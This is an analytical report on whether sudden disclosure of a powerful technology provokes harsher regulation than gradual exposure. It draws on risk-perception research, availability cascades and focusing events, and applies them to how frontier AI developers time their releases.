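# Does sudden disclosure of a powerful technology provoke harsher regulation than gradual exposure?

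## What is being compared, and how harshness can be measured

Some powerful technologies become public knowledge overnight, while others emerge in small steps over years. Governments have responded to both kinds in ways that range from doing nothing to passing criminal laws. The question is whether sudden disclosure explains part of this variation by provoking harsher regulation than gradual exposure does. The answer matters to anyone who controls the timing of an announcement, which at present means chiefly the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that have begun to ask them to slow down.

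AI developers have argued for gradual exposure for several years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said a gradual transition to AI systems smarter than humans was better than a sudden one because it would give policymakers and institutions time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place". OpenAI was arguing for well-timed rules and did not promise that they would be mild. Fortune (2025) reported that the company described progress toward such systems as a continuous evolution with no sudden leap, and again recommended iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public so that society can adjust between steps. Governments have their own reasons for favouring gradual release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. *The US government asks OpenAI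 to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) gave security as the reason.

### When a capability exists, when people learn of it, when they use it

People arguing about pace often conflate three dates that can be years apart: when a capability first exists, when it is disclosed and when it is widely used.

The gap between a technology's existence and its disclosure is a current concern in AI. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described models inside Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than anything on public sale. Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimated the gap at Anthropic. Using a chart by the evaluation organisation METR, he compared the company's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September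 2026, and found an average difference of about five points on a capability index. The chart dates an internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, but one could equally use the end of training or the day a tester first noticed what the model could do. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy prefers the last of these, arguing in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that disclosure should come closer to when a company notices a new capability, so that the public has longer to prepare.

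A developer can disclose a technology without releasing it. When an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an unreleased version of Claude had helped produce, the public learned what the model could do without being able to use it. Disclosure can also be partial. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence and publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

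Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered outsiders more information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing power is used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text, although he expected it to show competitors where OpenAI stood. Figures like these shorten the time between a capability's existence and its disclosure, at least for specialists. They probably don't do so for legislators or newspaper readers, and a capability that only specialists know about can still shock everyone else.

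Wide use usually comes last. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* calls the gap between what models can do and what people do with them "capability overhang". As a sign of this gap, it reports that a typical power user draws on seven times as much of a model's thinking as a typical user. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes a hopeful view, also based on slow uptake, that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread as the printing press and the internet did, leaving society time to adapt. That view may be right about use, but it doesn't settle anything about disclosure, because a technology can become famous almost at once and still take twenty years to spread.

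### Sudden, gradual and quiet

Slow development can still end in a shock. In an invented example, a maker of hearing aids spends nine years on a microphone that picks out speech through walls. The first version works through a sheet of plaster, and each year's version is slightly better than the last, so the firm's engineers are never surprised. The firm tells nobody. In the ninth year, a newspaper prints the transcript of a conversation that someone recorded from the house next door, and the public learns of all nine years' progress at once.

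This is *sudden disclosure*, in which a capability becomes widely known at once to people who did not expect it, however quickly or slowly it was developed. Under *gradual exposure*, the public and officials knowingly encounter a technology in steps, with time to react between them. The hearing-aid firm would have produced gradual exposure if it had sold each year's model with the range printed on the box.

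The word "knowingly" matters because the firm could instead have put the microphone into baby monitors without mentioning it on the box. After nine years, two million homes would have one and hardly anybody would know. This is *quiet introduction*, in which a technology spreads gradually without most people knowing, so its later discovery can be a shock. A similar worry arose over modified crops. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a binding treaty on the movement of modified organisms across borders. *Oversight of emerging science and technology*, a 2019 study by Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues for the research charity Wellcome, traces the treaty partly to developing countries' fear that such organisms would enter "without their knowledge".

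A technology introduced quietly is easy to misclassify, because its sales grow gradually but the public learns about it suddenly, through news coverage. An analyst who sorts cases by date of first sale will classify the baby monitors as gradual exposure and, if a ban follows, will count it as evidence that gradual exposure does not soften regulation.

### Four measures of harshness

Harshness means how restrictive a regulatory response is, regardless of whether that response is appropriate. An overall impression of severity is too imprecise for comparing cases, so it helps to judge four things separately.

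*Speed* is the number of days from disclosure to the first official act of any kind, including a public warning, an inquiry or an order under an old statute. The date of the final law would be a poor substitute, because it depends as much on the legislative process as on the level of alarm. *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer, 2024) divides the life of a regulated technology into laissez-faire, awareness, politicisation, regulation and a cool-off in which authorities apply the new rules. According to the paper, getting from politicisation to a finished law can take a long time because democratic procedure is slow, the subject is complex, or the technology changes partway through, as happened when the large general-purpose systems known as foundation models appeared during work on the EU's AI Act.

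*Legal force* varies widely among the measures that Gunashekar and colleagues count as oversight, which are guidelines, standards, public engagement, regulation and legislation. A rough ranking from weakest to strongest is advice, voluntary agreements, conditions on public funding, binding rules with fines, and offences that carry prison.

*Breadth* is the range of activities (research, manufacture, sale or use), people and places that a restriction covers. Guitton and colleagues describe two early rules for motor vehicles that differ in breadth. The British Locomotive Act of 1865 applied nationwide but allowed self-propelled vehicles on public roads if at least three people operated each one and one of them walked at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars altogether, but only within its own borders.

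*Duration* is how long the restriction lasted. Graubünden, for example, kept its ban from 1900 to 1925. Measuring duration means tracking the strictest measure separately from whatever replaces it. Guitton and colleagues note that very few technologies that become a political issue ever return to laissez-faire, so if any surviving rule counted as the original restriction, nearly every case would score as permanent.

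Suppose now that the government answers the newspaper's story about the hearing-aid firm as follows.

| Official act | Days after disclosure | Legal force | Breadth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer agency urges shops to stop sales | 6 | Advice | Sale to private buyers | 8 weeks, until the decree |
| Emergency decree | 62 | Criminal law, up to two years in prison | Sale to and possession by private persons; hospitals and research exempt | 18 months |
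| Licensing statute | 610 | Binding rule with fines | Sale without a licence | Still in force |

The response in this case took six days (speed), used criminal law (force), covered private sale and possession (breadth), and imposed a ban lasting eighteen months (duration). A neighbouring country might wait three years and then permanently outlaw all research on such microphones. Its response would be far slower, but far harsher in breadth and duration. Adding these measures into a single score would be a mistake, because it would assume a conversion rate between days of delay and years of prohibition, and none exists.

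Speed is a flawed measure of harshness because measuring it requires a starting date, which sudden disclosure provides and gradual exposure, by definition, does not. If an analyst counts from the first product on sale, governments will appear slow to respond to gradual technologies, but largely because of that choice of starting date. A difference in speed alone is therefore weak evidence that surprise makes regulation harsher. Differences in force, breadth and duration are stronger evidence.

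### Why the comparison is hard

The studies cover few cases. Guitton and colleagues examine five technologies and concede that a general proof of their thesis, that distrust drives regulation, would require a review of all new technologies. Gunashekar and colleagues examine ten. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examines four: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The total is nineteen, but the number of separate technologies is smaller because genetic modification appears in all three studies and encryption in two.

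These cases are also not a random sample. Vermeer chose his mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. Gunashekar and colleagues asked experts around the world for examples of oversight, added more from web searches, and agreed on the final ten with Wellcome. Both methods suit studies meant to learn from past governance. They can mislead on the question of sudden disclosure, because a breakthrough that drew no official reaction is not an example of oversight and is unlikely to be included.

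Some made-up numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose fifty technologies are disclosed suddenly and fifty gradually, and five in each group are eventually banned. The true rate is 10% either way, so surprise makes no difference. But a shock followed by a ban makes a good story, so historians write about all five sudden bans and only two of the gradual ones. Someone who reads the histories would then conclude that surprise more than doubles the risk. Historians also leave out the ninety technologies that nobody banned, which would have corrected the error.

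The comparison may also be confounded, because a third factor may produce both the surprise and the harsh rules. If people want strict rules for technologies that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic to them (psychologists call this dread risk), and the same technologies also tend to be new and poorly understood (unknown risk), then alarm and surprise will occur together, and we can't determine from a tally of cases which one influenced the regulator. Secrecy can strengthen this link. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, because many employees think they are unsafe to release. If companies held back whatever frightened them most, the most dangerous capabilities would also surprise the public most, and the rules that followed might be due entirely to the danger.

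The bias can also run the other way. Security concerns led to the staggered release of GPT-5.6. The government's request was a restriction, imposed quickly and with little legal force, and it made the release gradual. A careless researcher would record this as a gradual release that drew government intervention, reversing cause and effect.

Earlier law also complicates the scoring. In the five-phase account, officials begin by applying the rules they already have, and a government whose statutes cover a new technology may not need to pass anything. Britain set up a licensing authority for fertility treatment and embryo research under a 1990 act, seven years before the public learned of the cloned sheep Dolly. A country with such a law can appear to react less harshly than one that has to legislate from nothing, even if its public is just as alarmed. A fair comparison looks at what was legal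 the day before disclosure and what was legal afterwards, and notes any earlier prohibition that already covered the technology.

An analyst also has to establish how a technology became known before looking at what the government did, using other records such as earlier press coverage, sales or parliamentary hearings. Otherwise, the analyst may infer the cause from the effect. Guitton and colleagues come close to this when they write that regulators' reaction "betrays their distrust", and when they suppose that distrust must have lain behind the red flag and the Graubünden ban. Distrust cannot explain a reaction that is itself the evidence for the distrust. The same circular reasoning can occur with surprise, because an event is easily taken for a shock when a panicky law followed it.

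The best test would hold the technology constant and vary only the manner of disclosure, with one country learning of it suddenly and a similar one gradually. This is seldom possible because news crosses borders, so the evidence comes from surveys, experiments and imperfect cases. There are three competing positions on this evidence. The first is that surprise itself makes regulation harsher, because it alarms the public and pushes officials to act before they understand what they are restricting. The second is that harshness depends on the kind of technology, trust in its makers and political circumstances, and that pace explains little more once these are known. The third is that gradual exposure makes people accept too much, so mild rules after a slow arrival may reflect habituation more than safety.

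## Dread risk, unknown risk and the wish for strict rules

If surprise makes regulation harsher, it probably does so by changing how people see a risk. Psychologists have measured perceptions of risk since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to rate dozens of hazards in questionnaires. Their results support part of the claim about surprise, but in these studies the demand for strict rules is more closely linked to dread than to novelty.

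### From ratings to two factors

The standard method comes from a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. Chauncey Starr had tried to infer from economic data how much risk people accept, assuming that society had already found a good balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. Fischhoff's group asked people directly instead. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands.

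Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study. Participants first judged either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others against it, so a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. They then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer or riskier the item would have to be. According to the instructions, an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice", so this answer is a rough measure of the wish for regulation.

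Participants also rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can prevent harm, whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread in their gut, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

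Many of these scales move together. Items that people rate as new, for instance, they also tend to rate as poorly understood. Factor analysis uses such overlaps to replace many scales with a few underlying scores. With two factors, an item's average rating on any one scale, once standardised, is roughly

rating ≈ a × U + b × D

Here U is the item's score for unknown risk and D is its score for dread risk. The loadings a and b are numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely the scale follows each factor. Because the two factors are uncorrelated, the squares of the loadings add up to the share of the scale's variation that the factors explain. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the scale for gut dread had loadings of −0.20 on unknown risk and 0.90 on dread risk. The squares are 0.04 and 0.81, so the factors explain 85% of the variation in that scale. Across all nine scales, they explain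 84%.

Researchers name each factor in a factor analysis by looking at which scales load most heavily on it. In the version that became standard, dread risk combines perceived lack of control, gut fear, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

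### Dread and strict regulation

In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic mapped 81 hazards on these two axes, using ratings of 18 characteristics. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the more dread risk ordinary people saw in a hazard, the riskier they thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. The three researchers call dread risk the most important factor and describe no comparable pattern for unknown risk.

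The League members and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items, but experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths expected in a year. If regulators think like the experts, public dread will affect the rules only to the extent that regulators answer to the public.

DNA technology was in the quadrant of the map where both dread and unknown risk are high, along with nuclear reactors and radioactive waste. In 1987 Slovic forecast that, after an accident, DNA technology could face some of the opposition the nuclear industry then faced. Because the forecast assumed an accident, it is a weaker guide to what happens when scientists announce a new ability and nobody has been hurt.

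### Small accidents as warnings

Unknown risk matters mainly through signal potential, which is how far people take one event as a warning that similar or worse events will follow. Slovic and his co-authors developed the idea to explain the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers from it. But it led to stricter regulation, more expensive reactors and less use of existing ones around the world, which a model that counted only deaths could not have predicted.

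In a first test, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. In one, a bus skidded on ice and 27 people died, but people learned nothing new about buses from it. In another, a reactor core partly melted, killing one person but releasing no radiation outside the plant. In a third, a mysterious illness killed ten people working with recombinant DNA. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of worry, of the need for publicity and of the effort worth spending on prevention rose with how much the accident revealed about the hazard, and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

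A second test used 30 hazards from all parts of the map. For each one, 78 students rated how far an accident killing one or two people would serve as a warning to society. This rating, called signal potential, correlated 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. If the two factors are uncorrelated, unknown risk accounts for about half of the variation in signal potential (0.71²) and dread risk for about a third (0.58²).

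So people can take a small event involving an unfamiliar technology as a serious warning. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives a wider framework for how such reactions grow as they spread through society.

### The same hazards 35 years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited participants online in August 2013 and kept 75 after removing people who weren't reading the instructions. The 30 hazards were the same as in 1978, and their rankings had changed little, with a correlation between old and new of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit.

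The ratings of individual characteristics had moved more. On the scale from new (1) to old (7), the average rose from 4.41 to 5.33. On the scale from precisely known (1) to unknown (7), the average fell from 3.78 to 2.99 for knowledge among the people exposed and from 2.98 to 2.40 for scientific knowledge. The average for gut dread barely changed, from 2.85 in 1978 to 2.84 in 2013. After thirty-five years, people rated these technologies as older and better understood but, on average, no less dreadful, which bears on whether gradual exposure calms people. Some technologies did move, with commercial aviation falling on the dread axis and vaccinations and school and college football rising on both axes.

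Nuclear power and vaccinations show how the two dimensions can come apart.

| Average rating in 2013 | Nuclear power | Vaccinations |
|---|---|---|
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.73 | 4.34 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to those exposed | 3.59 | 4.27 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to science | 2.47 | 2.68 |
| Immediate (1) or delayed (7) harm | 4.39 | 5.18 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.19 | 3.71 |
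| Kills singly (1) or in large numbers (7) | 5.97 | 2.56 |
| Calm (1) to gut dread (7) | 5.28 | 2.57 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.71 | 3.28 |
| Perceived risk (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 20 |
| Times safer it would have to be | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Participants saw vaccinations as slightly older than nuclear power but less well understood and slower to cause harm, which on balance made vaccinations the more unknown risk. Yet they gave nuclear power more than three times the perceived risk, whereas vaccinations should have seemed at least as dangerous if unknown risk were the main source of alarm. The large differences between the two were on the scales for catastrophe, gut dread, fatality and control. Participants also wanted a bigger reduction in nuclear power's risk, though that gap was much smaller.

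In 1978, the riskier people thought an item was, the more they wanted its risk reduced. The correlation was 0.66 among participants who had first judged risks and 0.75 among those who had first judged benefits. In 2013 the figures were 0.19 and 0.25, neither distinguishable from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, but on average participants said they needed to be only 1.0 to 1.1 times safer. The 33 participants who had judged risks wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer. These answers are odd enough that someone should repeat the study before anyone concludes that fear and the wish for regulation are no longer linked. For now, they weaken the case for using perceived risk as a proxy for demand for rules.

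### What this predicts about surprise

Sudden disclosure makes a technology look new and poorly understood, and often reveals something people could not observe. It should therefore raise unknown risk first, which should in turn raise signal potential, so that people take the announcement as a warning of more to come. Because the wish for strict regulation follows dread risk, surprise should produce a strong demand for rules mainly when people already dread the technology. Slovic and his co-authors placed microwave ovens among the unknown but undreaded hazards, so a surprise about them should cause more curiosity and worry than calls for prohibition.

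The claim that surprise increases demand for strict rules more when people dread a technology assumes that dread and unknown risk interact, which the surveys did not test. If demand were just a weighted sum of the two, a surprise that raised unknown risk by a given amount would raise demand by the same amount whether or not people dreaded the technology.

A threshold could make the same surprise lead to a ban on one technology but not another. Suppose a voter adds a technology's dread and unknown-risk scores and wants a ban once the total reaches 10. A reactor design starts at 8 and a microwave oven at 4. A surprise adds 3 to each, bringing the reactor to 11 and the oven to 7, so the voter wants to ban only the reactor. A warning that there is more to come could have a similar effect, because it is more alarming when what is coming could kill thousands. Both mechanisms are plausible, but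 we can't tell from the correlations whether either one operates.

Quiet introduction might work differently because it can also raise dread. People who discover that a company has exposed them to a technology for years without telling them learn that they had no choice or control. In the 2013 data, lack of control belonged clearly to the dread factor, while involuntary exposure belonged about equally to the dread and unknown factors. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), however, found that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the risks studied. If that result holds more widely, resentment at having had no say may influence people separately from dread and novelty.

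### Problems with the inference

People seem to have dreaded many new technologies for reasons other than their newness. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed ratings that Slovic's group had collected from 175 people, using 84 of the original 90 hazards. Taken alone, newness predicted dread fairly well, with newer hazards more dreaded (standardised coefficient 0.42). Once they controlled for other traits, such as the threat to future generations and the potential for catastrophe, the coefficient shrank to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

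Fox-Glassman and Weber's results on unknown risk are mixed. When they predicted perceived risk from the two factors, a one-unit rise in dread risk added 4.36 points and a one-unit rise in unknown risk subtracted 4.48, so people judged a danger riskier the better they thought it was understood. When the researchers used the nine separate scales instead, people judged newer hazards riskier. With only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, the effect of any one scale is hard to isolate, so neither result settles how novelty affects perceived risk.

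A more basic problem is that all these analyses compare different hazards, whereas disclosure changes what people think about a single technology. A pattern across many hazards may not hold within one of them. Slovic and his co-authors tested this with ratings from 95 laypeople. Across 30 hazards, the correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.68. When they instead compared different people's ratings of the same hazard, the correlation averaged only 0.19. Familiarity had almost no correlation with perceived risk in either analysis.

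Some of this drop is expected, because averaging over many people removes careless answers and differences in how people use a scale, and a correlation can't appear when everyone gives nearly the same rating. To get more varied ratings, Gardner and colleagues recruited 367 people likely to disagree for a 1982 study of nuclear power, including environmental campaigners and nuclear engineers, and found many of the relationships seen across hazards. In Slovic's data, the link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it held up better than the others, falling from 0.81 across hazards to an average of 0.43 within them. At least in these older surveys, people who thought a technology was riskier tended to want more done about it. But these are differences between people at one moment, and none of the analyses followed anyone through a disclosure.

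The samples are another weakness. Most of the results come from League members, students, a business club and online workers, and 52% of the 2013 participants were Democrats. The similar rankings in 1978 and 2013 are reassuring, because the two groups were recruited decades apart and by different methods. But *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that nearly all the studies share the same misleading method, so agreement between them can't establish that the method is valid. It adds that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. Fox-Glassman and Weber's two factors explained 60% of the variation in the averages for 30 hazards, but averaging had already removed the disagreement between individuals.

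### Where AI falls on the map

Researchers often assume that AI is a new and uncontrollable hazard. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, rely on earlier work to call it "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". They analyzed answers from 5,255 US adults to nine Pew Research Center survey questions about AI's risks, and sorted people with similar patterns of answers into four groups: Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). Groups that worried more about AI also considered local driving hazards, such as speeding, more serious. Some of the alarm about AI may therefore come from a general tendency to see danger, which the manner of disclosure would do little to change.

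There is better evidence that some AI risks are hard for the public to observe. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 US participants scenarios in which a fictional chatbot failed. Participants widely recognised failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that start with the developer, such as problematic collection of data. An exposé of those practices could shock even people who use chatbots every day.

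How much dread AI inspires depends on which of its risks people have in mind. *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. People worried more about present problems such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings of catastrophe. These problems can be grave, but they lack the sudden mass death that makes a hazard rank high on dread.

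People also consider benefits when they judge a technology. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared the public's views of AI with those of academic AI experts, who saw less risk. In judging AI overall, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and experts gave it about a third as much. Gregory and Mendelsohn had already found lower dread for things that people enjoy or that bring economic gains. Disclosing an AI system that can design both medicines and poisons might therefore raise unknown risk while the system's benefits limit dread.

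The closest evidence on rules comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in which respondents chose between regulatory packages with varying features. Those who saw AI as unpredictable preferred packages that put safety first more strongly than those who saw it as predictable. Unpredictability resembles unknown risk, since people can't predict what they don't understand, but it also implies a lack of control, which is part of dread risk. The experiment varied the packages but only measured respondents' beliefs about AI, so it doesn't show that making AI seem less predictable would change anyone's preferences.

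*A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) identifies familiarity and trust among the influences on how people see AI's risks, and notes a lack of systematic research on how these perceptions form. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence from a public talk and discussion at Harvard University about whether AI threatens human existence. The audience's median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates rose less among people who already knew the subject well (the correlation between familiarity and the size of the change was −0.38), as one would expect if new information has more effect on people who haven't met it before. This is weak evidence about the wider public, because people who choose to attend such an event may be unusually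 ready to worry about AI. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority, which is compatible with anything from more research funding to a ban.

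## The case that surprise brings harsher rules

The best explanation of how surprise could lead to harsher regulation has four steps. A surprise draws heavy coverage, the coverage makes the danger easy to imagine, officials start to fear blame for doing nothing, and they adopt the first available remedy, which is often a ban or a pause. Scholars have studied all four steps, though mostly after accidents and pollution scandals, when people had suffered harm or believed they had.

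### How a signal grows

Kasperson and colleagues took the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens some parts of a message and weakens others before passing it on. Scientists, regulators, journalists, campaign groups and friends all pass on news of a risk, and any of them can amplify or weaken it. Society's response can then amplify it again, for instance when politicians take up the risk in an election campaign.

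In their account, four features of information can amplify a risk: how much of it there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it calls to mind. Heavy coverage can frighten people even when it is balanced, because reassurance may not cancel out fear. Public arguments between experts give the impression that nobody understands the hazard. One dramatic report, during the Three Mile Island accident, warned that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days.

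Suddenness isn't one of the four, but it probably strengthens most of them. Three hundred articles about the hearing-aid firm's microphone would get little notice if spread over nine years, but in one week they would crowd out other news. Experts who commented that week would disagree more, because few of them would have examined the device. Reporters could also print the worst possibility before anyone had ruled it out.

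The reaction can also spread beyond the product that caused it. After bacteria contaminated a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, Switzerland ordered 200 tons of it burned. French rivals celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25% for all producers, including the French. If regulators react as shoppers did, a surprise from one company could bring rules for a whole industry. Alarm can also influence which dangers regulators look at. In 1984, when the public was worried about contaminated food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the fumigant ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant source.

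Kasperson and colleagues also describe the opposite process, attenuation, in which people show little interest in well-documented hazards such as smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. These everyday hazards seldom produce a startling event, so the contrast fits the claim about surprise. But a framework that includes both amplification and attenuation can explain almost any reaction after the fact, and they left open whether it would ever predict one.

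### Availability cascades

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how this shortcut can shape the beliefs of a whole society. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people repeat that belief, or keep quiet about their doubts, to avoid disapproval. Each alarmed statement makes the danger easier to call to mind, which convinces more people, who make more alarmed statements. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and they call the activists, officials or companies that try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

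Kuran and Sunstein build partly on threshold models, in which a tiny difference can decide the outcome. Suppose one member of a ten-person parliamentary committee will call for a ban unprompted, another will join once one colleague has done so, another once two have, and so on up to a member who waits for nine. All ten end up calling for a ban. If the member who needed one colleague had needed two, only the first member would have called for it, even though opinion on the committee was almost the same. Two very similar surprises could therefore have very different consequences.

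Their longest example is Love Canal, a disused waterway at Niagara Falls that the Hooker Chemical Company filled with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood later grew up around it. The canal overflowed in 1976, the local press reported residents' fears, and in 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began to organise her neighbours. That August the state health commissioner and President Carter both declared emergencies, and New York agreed to move 239 families. In early 1980 a study commissioned by the Justice Department, which other scientists eventually discredited, reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked the study to the press before the EPA's reviewers had seen it, and Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed the Superfund law the same year, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean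 up waste sites.

The Superfund law is binding, covers the whole country and remains in force, so it scores high on three of the four measures of harshness. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no abnormal health trends among Love Canal residents. Publicity was crucial to getting the law passed, but the EPA had been drafting a law on abandoned waste before the press made Love Canal famous. The case also resembles quiet introduction more than the unveiling of something new, since the waste had lain there for more than twenty years.

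### Blame and the nearest remedy

Officials can join a cascade without believing in the danger. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but still announced that it would seek changes in the law to make suspected carcinogens easier to ban. Kuran and Sunstein argue that once children seemed to be in danger, no official wanted a reputation for softness.

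The crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people in 1996, brought an even quicker reaction. Officials appear to have doubted that terrorists caused the crash, but they treated the theory as serious in public because denying it would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed new security measures 45 days after its creation, and President Clinton approved most of them within a month. The direct cost to taxpayers was an estimated $400 million a year, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile.

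An official who cares about blame may restrict a technology that is probably harmless. Suppose a minister thinks a newly disclosed technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If she permits it and the disaster happens, she loses 100 points of political standing. If she bans it needlessly, she loses 4 points because industry complains. Her expected loss is 5 points if she permits it and 3.8 (0.95 × 4) if she bans it, so she bans it. If a year of study had lowered her estimate to 2%, her expected losses would have been 2 points and 3.9 points, and she would have permitted it. Gradual exposure helps the technology in this example only because the study was reassuring, and the study could just as well have raised her estimate to 10%.

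Alarm also affects which dangers receive precautions at all. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, points out that nobody can take precautions against everything, because precautions create hazards of their own. When the precautionary principle seems to give clear guidance, it is often because one risk comes to mind more easily than the others.

It is less certain that officials will then choose a ban. None of Kuran and Sunstein's three main cases ended in a government ban on a technology. Love Canal led to relocations and a clean-up law (Superfund), Flight 800 led to airport security measures, and Alar's manufacturer chose to withdraw it from the US market. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 is a clearer example of a shock leading to a ban, because the US government suspended deepwater drilling for several months afterwards. Officials can write a suspension quickly and with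 little understanding of what went wrong, which makes it attractive when nobody has drafted anything else. Where a draft already exists, as with Superfund, a shock may speed its passage.

### Why rules change in bursts

Political scientists call the kind of shock that speeds up draft rules a "focusing event". Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare define it as an event that is harmful or could be, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers almost simultaneously. Because everyone learns of it together, neither officials nor companies can settle on a reassuring explanation before the public hears the news. Thomas Birkland, who developed much of this research, writes in a later paper that such events also give people who want a policy changed more effective arguments. This creates an opportunity for advocates, though they may fail to use it.

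Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a broader explanation, called punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A small circle of agencies, legislators and companies often controls an area of policy, and they can ignore complaints while its public image is good. If attention grows and turns negative, other committees, courts and levels of government step in. Policy therefore tends to stay much the same for years and then change a great deal in a short time.

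A simple model shows how resistance to changing laws could make a brief shock do lasting damage to a technology's prospects. Suppose a government changes a law only when the strictness people want differs from the law's current strictness by at least 12 points. The law starts at 0. A sudden disclosure pushes the strictness people want to 15, so the government passes a law at 15. A year later people have calmed down and want only 6, but the gap is now 9, which is too small to trigger a repeal. If the same people had met the technology gradually and moved from 0 to 6 without the spike, the government would have passed nothing. The temporary surprise has a permanent effect in this model because the 12-point threshold applies to removing rules as well as adding them.

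However, the model can also produce a sudden burst of rules without any surprise, because institutions respond slowly. If concern rises by one point a month, the government does nothing for eleven months and then passes a law when concern reaches 12 points. American nuclear power followed something like this path. Baumgartner and Jones found that its public image had turned negative years before Three Mile Island.

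### The argument for iterative deployment

If alarm and haste produce poor rules, one remedy is to avoid surprising people. OpenAI argued in its 2023 plan that a gradual transition would give institutions time and let people "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI and work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". Users relying on the availability heuristic would then have their own examples to draw on as well as those in the news.

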